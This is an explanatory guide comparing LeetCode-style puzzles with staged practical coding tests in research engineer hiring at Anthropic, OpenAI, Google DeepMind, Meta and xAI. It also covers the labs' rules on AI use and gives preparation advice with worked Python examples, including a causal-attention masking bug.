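# Practical Coding Interviews and LeetCode Puzzles in Research Engineer Hiring at Frontier AI Labs

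## How does a practical coding interview differ from a LeetCode puzzle?

Research engineers build and run the code for machine learning experiments. Frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), hire them partly through coding tests. Candidates often say that the labs favour realistic programming and debugging over the short algorithm puzzles that many software companies set. Programmers call those puzzles "LeetCode", after a website where many of them practise.

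Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* includes among its sample projects training language models to subvert the company's safety techniques, to see how well they can do it, and building tools to evaluate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic also advertises for interpretability engineers, who study what happens inside a model and run experiments "both quickly in toy scenarios and at scale in large models". Nearly all of this work involves writing code, and much of the difficulty is working out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

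The coding tests come in the middle of the hiring process. OpenAI's *Interview guide* gives a typical order: a résumé review, an introductory call with a recruiter or manager, one or more skills assessments, then four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. The skills assessment may be an online test, a coding session with an interviewer, or a take-home project. Final interviews for engineers can include more coding. *ML Job Interviews* (Sapora, 2026), a guide by a researcher who took a job at Google DeepMind, tells candidates to expect three to eight technical interviews in all.

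An online assessment usually runs in the browser with no interviewer present, and a program marks the answers. In a live round, an engineer watches over a video call while the candidate codes. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, technical candidates use Colab and CodeSignal, two browser-based coding tools, and may look things up as they go.

| Format | What the candidate does |
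|---|---|
| LeetCode puzzle | Solves a short, self-contained problem on algorithms and data structures in about 20 to 45 minutes, for marks on correctness and efficiency |
| Practical coding interview | Writes working code that resembles the job: builds to a specification, or extends, refactors (reorganises) or debugs a program |
| Staged task | Takes a practical test in which new requirements arrive in steps, and extends the earlier code to meet them |
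| ML coding interview | Writes a machine learning component, such as a training loop |
| ML debugging interview | Diagnoses and repairs faulty machine learning code |
| Take-home | Works alone on a longer test, in the candidate's own editor, within a set time |

Interviews can combine these formats. "Take-home" describes a test's conditions more than its content. GitHub lets candidates do its take-home with their preferred editor and operating system because it wants the exercise to resemble a working day there. *ML/Research Engineer interviews 2025* (asmekal, 2025) is a candidate's account of about 50 interviews at companies from start-ups to Meta. Eight were mainly LeetCode or general coding, three were ML coding, two involved coding with an AI assistant, two were take-homes and one was an unattended online test. Most of the rest were conversations or discussions of ML design.

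### A puzzle: Two Sum

Two Sum is probably the best-known LeetCode puzzle. The candidate receives a list of numbers and a target, and must find the two that add up to the target. LeetCode rates it "easy". *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (Bell, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show what technical interviews demand, and notes that LeetCode users report being asked it in interviews at Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn.

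The obvious method is to try every pair. Design Gurus' tutorial *1. Two Sum* notes that LeetCode's version allows lists of up to 10,000 numbers. At worst, the program would have to check all 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the work, which programmers write as O(n²).

The better method uses a hash table, a data structure that can report almost at once whether it contains a given item, however many items it holds. In Python:

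```python
def two_sum(numbers, target):
    seen = {}                          # number -> its position
    for i, x in enumerate(numbers):
        if target - x in seen:
            return seen[target - x], i
        seen[x] = i
```

Given the list 8, 3, 11, 5 and the target 16, the program reads 8 and looks for another 8 in the table, which is still empty, so it stores the 8. It reads 3, doesn't find 13, and stores the 3. It reads 11, doesn't find 5, and stores the 11. Then it reads 5, finds 11 and stops. The program has to look before it stores each number, or it would match the first 8 with itself. For 10,000 numbers, this takes at most 10,000 lookups and some memory for the table. Doubling the list doubles the work, so the running time is O(n).

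Solving Two Sum efficiently depends on one insight, which is that storing the numbers already read reduces the search for a partner to a single lookup. Sapora tells candidates that an O(n²) answer "doesn't count as a solution", so by that standard a candidate who writes flawless code for the slow method fails. The insight is also easy to memorise. Sapora advises anyone stuck on a practice problem for more than 15 minutes to look up the solution, understand it, mark it for review and move on. A candidate who has done that with Two Sum can write the six lines in a couple of minutes, and an interviewer who sees only those lines cannot tell whether the candidate worked out the solution or remembered it.

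Interviewers have ways around this. In the traditional technical interview, as Bell and colleagues define it, candidates think aloud while they write, so the interviewer hears their reasoning as well as seeing the answer. asmekal found that after a quick solution, interviewers usually asked the candidate to use less memory, solve a harder version, or describe the tests they would write. Each of these reveals a little more about the candidate, but they all have to fit into a 45-minute slot that, at Meta, holds two problems.

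### A staged task: a key-value store

CodeSignal, which sells coding tests to employers, describes one staged format in its *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021). The candidate has 90 minutes for one project with four levels, and each level adds functions without changing how the earlier ones behave. The full project takes about 110 to 160 lines of code. The framework deliberately leaves out complex algorithms.

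In a hypothetical task of this kind, the project is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. It holds the settings of training runs.

At level 1, the candidate writes three functions that save, read and delete a setting. Python's built-in dictionary, which is a hash table, already provides nearly all of this, so ten lines are enough. Level 2 adds prefix search, so a request for "run7/" returns every setting name that begins with those characters. The candidate can implement this with a loop over the names.

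Level 3 adds expiry times. Somebody may now save a setting at second 100 with a lifetime of 30 seconds, and from second 130 the store must behave as if that setting had never existed. Up to this point the dictionary has held bare values, and a bare value has no room for an expiry time. The candidate has to change what sits behind every name:

```python
store["run7/learning_rate"] = 0.001          # levels 1 and 2
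store["run7/learning_rate"] = (0.001, 130)   # level 3: value and expiry time
```

That one change breaks all the earlier code. The read function now returns a pair where its callers expect a number. Prefix search lists settings that have expired, and deletion reports success on a setting that should already be gone. A candidate in a hurry may leave the old dictionary alone and keep expiry times in a second one. But if somebody overwrites a temporary setting with a permanent one and the code doesn't clear the old expiry time, the permanent setting vanishes at second 130. A candidate who sent every read through one small helper function at level 1 has much less to repair.

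Level 4 adds backup and restore, and the correct behavior depends on the wording of the specification. Suppose the store makes a backup at second 110, when our setting has 20 seconds left, and restores it at second 500. If the backup holds the original expiry time, 130, the setting will already have expired. If the specification requires a restored setting to keep its remaining lifetime, it should last until second 520, and the candidate must recalculate the expiry time. A candidate who stores each setting as an object and edits it in place must also avoid making the backup with a shallow copy of the dictionary. The copy would point to the same objects, so later edits would change the backup too.

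None of these steps needs a clever idea. An interviewer can watch whether the candidate reads the specification closely, asks about the ambiguous case, and reruns the old tests after a change, and whether they fix a bad early decision or patch around it. An interviewer can't see any of this with Two Sum, because the problem ends before a second requirement is added.

Some of that advantage disappears in an unattended assessment, where the employer may see little beyond the number of tests passed. CodeSignal argues that the score still reflects design, since a poor early structure takes a long time to refactor and leaves less time for the last levels. That is plausible, though CodeSignal sells the assessment, and speed clearly counts for a lot as well. The company's time estimates for the levels add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only the fastest candidates finish within the limit. Memorisation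 can also help with a staged task. A candidate who has heard that expiry times are coming will store pairs from the start and appear to be very good at design.

### Machine learning code that fails quietly

Tests can catch wrong code in Two Sum or the key-value store because it gives wrong answers, but faulty training code often runs to the end without an error and only learns badly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this point in 2019 in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors the training images but forgets to mirror their labels, and the network can still work fairly well. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) wrote 20 realistic bugs to evaluate a checking tool. In one, a programmer creates the optimizer, the component that updates a model's parameters, and then replaces the model's final layer. The optimizer still holds the old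 layer's parameters, so the new layer never changes, but the rest of the network adapts around it and the error falls anyway. Running the code exposed one of the 20 bugs, and training on a single small batch until the model fits it, a standard check, exposed six. Neither exposed the frozen layer. Gwardys picked the bugs, so they cannot show how common silent faults are. Of 28 problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow that the same paper examines, 13 stopped with an error message, nine were silent and six were not bugs.

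In an ML debugging interview, the candidate sees a program that may look healthy and, in asmekal's description, has to point out or fix everything wrong with it, so the interview tests suspicion as much as knowledge. Rora, a company that advises job candidates, reports that the planted bugs tend to be "stupid" rather than "hard". The interview only partly matches the job. *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of 14,227 recorded training runs, is based on the premise that finding such faults requires watching how training evolves, and an interview leaves little time for that. An ML coding interview is more like a LeetCode puzzle than its subject suggests. Sapora's list of things to be able to write from scratch includes a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and a simple training loop. Both are relevant to the job, but they are also standard code that a candidate can memorize,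 much as others memorize Two Sum.

### Where the two kinds overlap

Practical tasks still need data structures. One candidate for a software engineering job at Anthropic had to build an LRU cache, according to Interview Query, a site that summarises candidates' reports. An LRU cache is a fixed-size store that, when full, discards the entry that has gone unused for longest. To do this quickly, it needs a hash table to find entries and a linked list to keep them in order of use. A linked list is a chain in which each entry points to its neighbours. LeetCode has the same exercise, but the interview version was more practical because the candidate also had to handle errors and let several parts of a program use the cache at once.

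A small change to the specification can also turn a practical task into an algorithm puzzle. If the key-value store holds a few hundred settings, a simple loop is good enough for prefix search. With ten million settings and a thousand searches a second, the loop needs ten billion comparisons every second, and the candidate needs to know binary search, which searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. CodeSignal bars binary search from its staged tasks. But the company also sells a test with four separate questions, described in its *General Coding Framework*, so an invitation to "a CodeSignal assessment" does not by itself tell a candidate what to expect.

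A LeetCode puzzle can also be worded as a practical task. For example, an interviewer can make Two Sum sound like routine lab work by asking a candidate to find, among 10,000 documents, two whose lengths add up to exactly 4,096 tokens, so that together they fill one training example.

Subject matter is a poor way to tell the formats apart. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, scored 945 public preparation questions from LeetCode and many other sources by how far the knowledge they test is from ordinary software work. About 80.5% fell into the two closest categories and 7.7% into the two most distant. The scores apparently come from a single rater. The pool also mixes coding problems with questions about concepts, so the percentages do not describe LeetCode puzzles alone. Still, the result fits the examples above, where a hash table is useful in both formats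 but the candidate has to do different things with it. "Practical" and "LeetCode" are the ends of a range. Two Sum is near one end, a take-home project is near the other, and the LRU cache is somewhere in the middle, where a few more requirements or a stricter speed limit would move it toward one end or the other.

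## Which kind of interview do frontier labs use?

Interviews vary by lab, and within a lab by round. Anthropic and xAI appear to rely on practical tests in early rounds. OpenAI seems to prefer algorithm questions with a practical purpose, and applicants to Google DeepMind and Meta will probably still get LeetCode puzzles. The labs publish little of this information. Most of it comes from candidates' accounts, and few of those candidates were applying for research engineer jobs.

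### What the labs publish

Anthropic tells applicants more about whom it hires than about its interview questions. Its careers page advises them to know basic syntax and standard libraries well enough that looking things up "doesn't eat up your time", which suggests that speed matters. About half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining. The company also recommends that people with an engineering background apply as engineers, saying they will do better in the interviews. This implies that engineers and researchers face different interviews, or at least different standards. None of this rules out algorithm puzzles such as Two Sum, which require no machine learning knowledge.

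The format of OpenAI's skills assessment varies by team. For engineers, the company looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, "optimal performance, and good test coverage". Design and test coverage are hard to judge from the six lines that solve Two Sum, so those criteria suggest longer, practical tasks. LeetCode puzzles do measure optimal performance, however, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises not to use them.

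Google DeepMind's general public guide for applicants doesn't specify a coding format, though it links to a video for people whose job involves coding. It describes a four-stage process (initial interviews, skills interviews, final interviews and a decision) that is expected to take four to ten weeks. DeepMind sends applicants role-specific preparation material once it invites them to interview.

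xAI is more specific. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a London job building reinforcement learning systems, lists a coding assessment in any language, a live session on systems, a presentation of past work and a meeting with the team. The work is close to a research engineer's. In another advertisement, xAI's *Exceptional Engineer*, the first item becomes a "practical coding assessment". For a job in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement replaces the systems session with two sessions on designing training data. The company clearly adapts the later rounds to the job. Whether the coding assessment also changes, or one recruiter simply added the word "practical", is impossible to tell.

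The only explicit promise not to use LeetCode-style interviews comes from outside the frontier labs, from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests the labs' models for deceptive behaviour. Its autumn 2025 job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, includes the sentence "There are no LeetCode-style general coding interviews." Applicants instead did a take-home of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews close to the daily work. The organisation's current careers page, *We’re hiring*, describes much the same process but omits that sentence, so an applicant today would do well to ask whether it still applies.

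METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses a hiring process that is closer to the job itself. According to METR's *Careers*, applicants may face a code screen, paid take-home tests, technical interviews and an in-person work trial of about two days. The content of the code screen is not public, so applicants could still face a puzzle first.

### Anthropic's staged test, and what follows it

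Candidates have documented Anthropic's first coding test better than any other lab's. *Research Engineer Interview* (2023), a page on the company review site Glassdoor, has four anonymous reports from Anthropic applicants. In the newest, from April 2026, the applicant describes the online round as "Not leetcode but more about writing code fast to a spec". Each stage added constraints, and the applicant had to refactor quickly. An applicant in September 2024 described the same format in more detail. The test had four levels, all based on one system, and new functions forced changes to the first version. That person reached level three and was rejected.

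The most persuasive report is an angry one from June 2024. The applicant claimed to solve medium and hard algorithm problems without bugs in under 20 minutes, and had practised on the testing platform, but scored only about 50% on the staged task. The applicant concluded that nobody could type the solutions in time without having seen the problem before. Whether or not that is right, being good at LeetCode puzzles had not helped this applicant much. In the fourth report, from May 2023, an applicant scored 980 out of 1,000 and was still turned down, perhaps because of a visa.

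A blogger who applied for an Anthropic research fellowship faced both a practical coding test and a LeetCode-style problem. *I failed my Anthropic interview* (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025) describes a 90-minute test with four levels, each of which opened only when the code passed every test for the level before. The blogger finished with two minutes to spare and advised others to forget about running times and fancy algorithms. The next stage was an hour of live coding with an interviewer on a medium-level LeetCode problem "with a twist". The blogger found this easier than the usual session at a large technology company, but recommended ordinary LeetCode practice for it.

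The last exercise, a five-hour take-home, was the most like the job. Fellows investigated one of Anthropic's models as a black box and then presented their findings. The blogger, whose application had already ended after a 15-minute research discussion, saw the assignment only because the company sent a link by mistake.

Preparation firms describe a similar mixture for software engineers. interviewing.io, which sells mock interviews, spoke to Anthropic engineers in 2026 for *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*. The guide describes the first test as a task that grows more complex, such as a bank with several types of transaction, and explicitly distinguishes it from a LeetCode problem. It calls the later coding rounds "algorithmic", though more practical than questions taken straight from LeetCode. A candidate may solve a problem with Python's standard library and then have to build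 the same data structure from scratch. Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, comes up in several rounds, as it did in the LRU cache problem.

One engineer told interviewing.io that the specification in the first test was too vague to understand by reading alone, and that the only way to work out its meaning was to run the code repeatedly and see which hidden tests failed. With no interviewer to ask, candidates have to guess and check quickly. Research engineers often do this too, but it is a different skill from reading a specification carefully.

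Interviews for more senior roles may focus more on system design. An applicant for a senior engineering job at Anthropic wrote on Glassdoor that the questions were "not purely LeetCode-style". One was to design a system that routes requests across several servers and handles limited capacity and failures.

### OpenAI and xAI

Accounts of OpenAI's coding questions disagree about how hard they are. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025) describes research hiring, including an interview about a paper that the candidate receives a few days ahead. It calls the coding questions "very, very hard" and says they cover software engineering rather than machine learning, and that the process as a whole is more about coding than research. University of Miami's *Get a Job at OpenAI* (2025), published four months later, reports that candidates generally rate the coding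 assessments as average in difficulty. Both may be accurate for different teams. These ratings don't show whether OpenAI uses practical tasks or puzzles, because either can be hard.

interviewing.io gives a clearer picture in *OpenAI’s Interview Process & Questions*, which again concerns software engineers. OpenAI asks about algorithms and data structures, but in the form of things "you might do at work". Recurring topics include data structures that depend on time and stores that keep several versions of their data. The key-value store with expiry times and backups would fit comfortably among them. Interviewers want code that is fast enough now and flexible enough to change later. On the range from Two Sum to a take-home project, this puts OpenAI near the LRU cache. An applicant who has practised only puzzles may struggle with the changing requirements, and one who has practised only practical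 tasks may choose a data structure that is too slow.

Applicants to xAI describe more practical interviews. In Glassdoor's *Member Of Technical Staff Interview* (2025), a newly hired member of technical staff recalled a short coding challenge at a whiteboard and a system design question, and said the conversation felt like real engineering "rather than abstract puzzles". In December 2025, a software engineering applicant had to design a file system in stages "from start to end", according to Glassdoor's *xAI Software Engineer Interview Questions*.

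*Member of Technical Staff Interview Experience*, published by Exponent, another preparation firm, describes a rougher process that ended in rejection. The applicant first completed a four-hour take-home that felt like shipping a small product with AI. In the live round, held at one in the morning during a company hackathon, the applicant had to make sense of a large, unfamiliar piece of code. Understanding other people's code quickly is a realistic requirement. These three accounts fit xAI's advertisements, but they are a small sample, and the interviews had little else in common.

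### Google DeepMind and Meta

The best evidence against the claim that frontier labs avoid LeetCode is a guide by Sapora, who applied for research scientist jobs and received offers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Cohere and Isomorphic Labs. Sapora lists two kinds of technical interview that candidates had to prepare for: LeetCode-style problems, usually Medium or Hard, and ML coding and debugging. The guide is recent, its author is named, and the offers make resentment over rejection an unlikely motive.

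Sapora describes a structure that most companies roughly followed but doesn't say which company set which problem, so the guide can't prove that Google DeepMind in particular used LeetCode puzzles. The guide also doesn't contradict the reports of Anthropic's staged test, because Anthropic replied too late for Sapora to complete its process. Sapora treats research scientist and research engineer interviews together and warns that either can include "almost anything", so the difference in role matters less than it might seem.

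The first-hand evidence on Google DeepMind's research engineer interviews is old. In Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2021), someone the lab hired that year described a two-hour quiz on computer science, mathematics, machine learning and statistics, followed by one machine learning interview and one coding interview. According to Design Gurus' *What Is the Google DeepMind Interview Process Like?*, the lab now runs three different sets of interviews, and the one for software engineers resembles senior hiring at Google, with hard algorithmic coding. An applicant for a research engineer role who reads a software engineer's account may therefore prepare for the wrong interviews.

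Meta is the clearest example of a lab that uses puzzles. The preparation firm IGotAnOffer reports that Meta's guide to its technical screen lists eight topics in data structures and algorithms, and that the problems are typically medium to difficult. This is consistent with asmekal's account of two problems in a 45-minute slot.

Smaller AI companies have also used puzzles openly. In *Our technical hiring process* (2023), the start-up Imbue told applicants that its coding problems most resembled medium-to-hard LeetCode ones. It employed dedicated interviewers from outside its technical staff to give every candidate a consistent experience. Puzzles have a practical advantage here that candidates rarely mention, because someone who doesn't do the job can run the same short problem repeatedly, while judging a debugging session or a take-home usually requires an engineer who knows the work.

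### Rules on AI use

AI companies mostly forbid AI in their coding tests. Anthropic at first banned it from applications too. Burleigh's *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (2025) dates that ban to May 2025 and reports that the company wanted to see applicants' "non-AI-assisted communication skills". Anthropic had changed the policy by July. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages applicants to write the first draft of a résumé themselves and then polish it with Claude, the company's AI model. It also encourages them to practise interview answers with Claude.

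The change had little effect on the coding tests. Candidates must complete take-homes and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. Candidates who are allowed to look things up may therefore read a library's documentation but not ask Claude for the solution. Anthropic uses Claude to develop interview questions and transcribe interviews, but not to make hiring decisions. Google DeepMind also prohibits AI in live interviews and interview tasks unless it tells candidates otherwise. OpenAI prohibits AI in interviews too, according to interviewing.io.

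Google, which runs its interviews separately from DeepMind's, is trying the opposite. According to Digital Today, Business Insider reported on 7 May 2026 on an internal plan to let some software engineering candidates use an AI assistant. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) describes a "code comprehension" round in which the candidate reads an existing codebase, finds bugs and improves its performance with help from Gemini, Google's AI model. Interviewers assess how well the candidate writes prompts, checks the output and debugs. Google planned to begin in the second half of 2026 with selected US teams hiring for junior and mid-level jobs, and a spokesperson confirmed the pilot.

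The same plan replaces one traditional technical interview for early-career applicants with a session on open-ended engineering problems, so Google is moving toward practical interviews for at least some jobs. By October, *Google diz que fluência em IA agora é exigida em vagas* (Fraga, 2026) was reporting that Google required AI fluency for software engineering jobs and was testing Gemini in interviews. None of this shows that Google DeepMind has changed its interviews for research engineers.

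Meta began earlier. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* describes internal messages in which the company told staff that some candidates would have an AI assistant and asked employees to volunteer for mock interviews. Hello Interview, an interview preparation firm, quotes Meta as saying that the format is closer to how its developers will work and "makes LLM-based cheating less effective". The firm's reports come from candidates for software engineering and engineering management jobs. One very senior candidate said the assistant repeatedly made up wrong answers to a maze problem. Finding a way through a maze is a standard algorithm exercise, so adding an AI assistant does not by itself make an interview practical.

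### How reliable are the accounts?

None of the four Anthropic applicants on Glassdoor's research engineer page received an offer, and they describe the staged first test but no live coding round. The fellowship applicant who passed that test got a LeetCode-style question in the next round. If most people who write about Anthropic never get past the first test, its interviews will seem more practical than they are. People who were hired could correct that impression, but they have less reason to post and more to lose by revealing questions their employer still uses.

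Confidentiality also makes the accounts vague. Google DeepMind asks everyone it interviews to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Candidates who comply can probably describe the general format but not the problem, so readers can't tell a plain LeetCode puzzle from a practical task that needs the same algorithm. Impressions of difficulty are even less reliable. The fellowship applicant who barely finished Anthropic's test retook it within a year, in 2025, and completed every stage in about 35 minutes. The blogger attributed the first result to a bad day, but practice is at least as likely an explanation.

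Several sources that look independent share text or draw on the same reports. *Get a Job at xAI* (University of Miami, 2026), on the university's careers site, describes the company's hiring in almost the same words as Exponent's *xAI interview process*. A student might reasonably trust the university more than a firm that sells interview preparation, without realising that the text is the same. *Google DeepMind Research Engineer Interview (questions, prep)* (Agbola, 2026) draws on official material, candidates, Glassdoor and Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, and interviewing.io also checks its interviews with engineers against Glassdoor reports. Because of this overlap, several guides that describe the same question may be relying on a single applicant's account.

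These firms also have something to sell. The Anthropic guide from interviewing.io advertises coaching by an Anthropic engineer and stresses how hard the interviews are to prepare for. Even a long first-hand review can be hard to use as evidence. Several lines of the senior applicant's Glassdoor report paraphrase Anthropic's published rules on AI, and it is unclear how much of the rest came from the interviews.

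These doubts apply less to the reports of Anthropic's staged test than to most others. Applicants for different jobs wrote them on different sites between 2024 and 2026, and they agree on details such as the four levels and the forced refactoring. One report came from a furious applicant who had no wish to flatter the company. No comparable set of reports exists for research engineers at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The ratings in the table below reflect how many first-hand reports there are, how recent they are and which jobs they concern.

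| Lab | What the lab states | What candidates and preparation firms report | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live coding tools; candidates may look things up | A four-level staged task, then live coding that can resemble LeetCode | Strong for the first test, weak for later rounds |
| OpenAI | Pair coding, take-homes or technical tests, depending on the team | Algorithm questions based on practical work | Weak to moderate; mostly second-hand, with disagreement about difficulty |
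| Google DeepMind | Role-specific preparation material; no public coding format | LeetCode puzzles, ML coding and ML debugging | Moderate for research scientists, weak for research engineers |
| Meta | Eight data structure and algorithm topics, according to IGotAnOffer | Two LeetCode puzzles in 45 minutes; an AI-assisted round for some software engineers | Fairly strong for puzzles, weak on whether research engineers get the AI-assisted round |
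| xAI | A coding assessment, "practical" in one advertisement, and job-specific sessions | A staged file system, a take-home with AI, work in unfamiliar code | Moderate; few reports, but they fit the advertisements |

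## How should a candidate prepare?

Candidates can save the most effort by asking the recruiter which formats to expect. Teams differ so much that a candidate who starts studying at once may spend weeks preparing for the wrong test. According to an account of OpenAI's hiring published by Harvard FAS Career Services, engineering applicants get medium or hard LeetCode questions, while research applicants get coding questions that are not on LeetCode. A research engineer could be in either group. The recruiter also sends a two-sentence description of the technical interviews, which candidates should take seriously as a guide to what to study. OpenAI itself promises details and preparation material before the skills assessment.

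Anthropic's emails can be just as specific. In Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), one applicant reports an email that listed the later rounds as a 55-minute challenge in core Python with no libraries, a 55-minute challenge on working with language models in Colab, and a 15-minute research brainstorm. A candidate who receives that email doesn't need to revise PyTorch, the most common machine learning library, for the first challenge. If the email is vaguer, candidates can ask whether an interviewer will be watching, whether the code has to run, and whether they can look things up or use AI.

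People who have been through the process can supply some of the missing information. Yong and Joseph, a machine learning researcher and a programme manager at the AI safety nonprofit Constellation, wrote a guide to safety interviews for the forum LessWrong. They suggest asking researchers at the organisation for a 15-minute conversation, and expect more researchers to agree once the candidate has an interview.

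### Staged tasks

CodeSignal's published sample of a staged task, a simplified file-hosting service, is a good first practice run. Its four levels are much like those of the key-value store: basic functions, a prefix search (here for the ten largest matching files), limited lifetimes and a rollback to an earlier state.

Candidates should practice in a plain browser editor, with a 90-minute timer and no autocomplete. CodeSignal expects level 1 to take at least 10 minutes, level 2 at least 20, and the last two at least 30 each, so to finish, a candidate has to reach level 2 by minute 10, level 3 by minute 30 and level 4 by minute 60. Most people will miss those times, but they can use them to see which level is taking too long. An applicant quoted in Glassdoor's *Anthropic Researcher Interview Questions* recommends taking the practice test to get used to the format.

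Much of the speed comes from knowing the language. The level 2 search has to put larger files first and break ties by name, which takes one line of Python:

```python
sorted(matches, key=lambda f: (-f.size, f.name))[:10]
```

Anthropic lets candidates look this up, but several such searches could use up the minutes that level 4 needs.

The first design should be simple. A small class that holds a file's name and size is enough for level 1, and an expiry time can be added later. Adding it from the start could be wasted work, because the next level may be about something else. CodeSignal advises reading the whole task before writing any code, but some versions, including the one the fellowship blogger took, hide the later levels at first.

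CodeSignal gives partial credit for every test passed, so candidates should submit often. They should also write their own tests where the specification is vague. The sample, for instance, doesn't specify whether a file still exists at the exact second its lifetime ends. The supplied tests may settle this, but a candidate who has written a test for it can rerun it after adding rollback in level 4 to check that the behavior hasn't changed. Repeating the same task mostly exercises memory, so it helps to change the later levels, for example by replacing lifetimes with a storage limit for each user.

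Candidates should write all this code without AI, both because most labs ban it in the real test and because relying on it can impair learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers took part in a learning task. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and were not significantly faster. People who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts, while people who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants in both experiments chose how to use the AI, so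 better learners may simply have asked for more explanations. A sensible compromise is to finish an attempt alone and then ask a model to criticise it.

### LeetCode puzzles

Sapora solved about 150 Medium problems, aiming for 20 minutes or less on each, and advises against spending much time on Hard ones. The first list to work through is Blind 75, a popular set of 75 problems, and the next, if time allows, is the longer NeetCode 150. Sapora wanted enough practice with each common pattern, such as binary search or exploring a graph, to write it quickly.

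asmekal considers both lists outdated and prefers a newer one, Grind75. The two also disagree about dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Sapora counts it among the basic patterns, while asmekal skipped it in later practice as repetitive and rarely asked. asmekal spent about 40 hours on puzzles, failed three of eight interviews that included them, and thought that twice the practice would have been enough to pass one of the three. Another was the first technical interview of the whole search.

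asmekal's advice not to skip boring problems comes from a narrow escape. One problem on LeetCode asks for a copy of a graph, a network of linked items, and asmekal had ignored it because Python has a built-in function for copying. It then came up in an interview. asmekal couldn't remember how to identify an object in Python, which an efficient solution needs, and scraped through with a slow one.

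Sapora's programme of 150 problems takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each. Half of the candidates in Bell and colleagues' survey spent four hours a week or less on interview preparation, and at four hours a week the programme would take three months. It is worth the time for someone applying to Google DeepMind, Meta or several companies at once. Someone applying only to Anthropic should practise staged tasks first and move on to puzzles after passing the first test, if the dates allow. For someone with only a week or two, the 75-problem list is better than half of the longer one because it covers more of the patterns.

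### ML coding

Sapora recommends at least a month of regular study for the technical interviews, and knows extremely impressive researchers who failed because they didn't prepare. Using machine learning every day is different from writing its components from memory against the clock. Sapora's baseline is to be able to write each of these from scratch:

- a complete transformer
- self-attention, in which the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) draw on one another, causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, and cross-attention, in which one sequence draws on another
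- flash attention, which gives the same result as ordinary attention but works in blocks to move less data through memory
- the backward pass of attention, which calculates how the error would change with each input, a job that libraries normally do automatically
- the forward and backward passes of a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network
- a basic training loop in PyTorch or JAX, another machine learning library.

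Candidates should start with the training loop and causal attention, which are also likely to come up in debugging interviews, and can leave flash attention for later. For most items, they can check their work without a tutor by running their own version and the library's on the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. They can check backward passes against the library's automatic gradients.

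asmekal passed all three ML coding interviews with little special preparation, having written such code at work for years. The questions included softmax (a function explained below) as a warm-up, attention, and top-p sampling, in which a model picks its next token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. One answer was wrong all the same. Asked for a loss function, asmekal copied a formula from a paper without thinking it through, although 30 seconds of recall would have produced the right one. asmekal also spent about 100 hours on deep learning theory, found that interviewers almost never went into that much detail, and estimated that 20 hours would have been enough.

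Engineers new to the field may want to choose an area before choosing exercises. In The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, Vlad Feinberg discusses the main areas of pre-training (the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data) and the steps engineers can take toward a job at a frontier lab.

### ML debugging: a worked example

Sapora found debugging interviews especially hard to practise for, because AI models couldn't reliably write convincingly buggy code. Reviewing one's own old code, or a friend's, worked better. Two candidates can also plant bugs for each other to find. Harvard FAS Career Services says OpenAI candidates may also have to add a feature after fixing the bugs, so it makes sense to practise both.

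The following bug is small enough to work through by hand. For each token, attention computes a score against every token in the sequence. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. In causal attention, a mask has to remove the later tokens.

Suppose a sequence has two tokens, and token 1 has a score of 0 with itself and ln 3 with token 2. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 1 and 3, and divides each by their total, 4. Without a mask, the weights are [0.25, 0.75]. Correct code sets the second score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the exponentials are 1 and 0 and the weights are [1, 0]. Faulty code runs the softmax first and then sets the second weight to zero, which gives [0.25, 0].

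```python
# wrong: masks after the softmax
weights = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1) * mask

# right: masks before the softmax
scores = scores.masked_fill(mask == 0, float("-inf"))
weights = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1)
```

The faulty version doesn't crash, and the forbidden weight is exactly zero, as it should be. But token 2 still supplied 3 of the 4 in the total, so token 1's output depends on a token it should ignore. If token 1 has a value of 8, its output should be 8 but is 2. If token 2 changes so that its score drops to 0, the weights become [0.5, 0] and token 1's output rises to 4.

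One check is to add up each row of weights. The first row comes to 0.25 instead of 1. The last row is no help, because the last token may draw on the whole sequence and its weights add up to 1 even in the faulty code. The other check is to change a future token and see whether earlier outputs move:

```python
model.eval()                                  # turns off dropout
before = model(tokens)
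tokens[:, -1] = (tokens[:, -1] + 1) % vocab_size
after = model(tokens)
assert torch.allclose(before[:, :-1], after[:, :-1], atol=1e-5)
```

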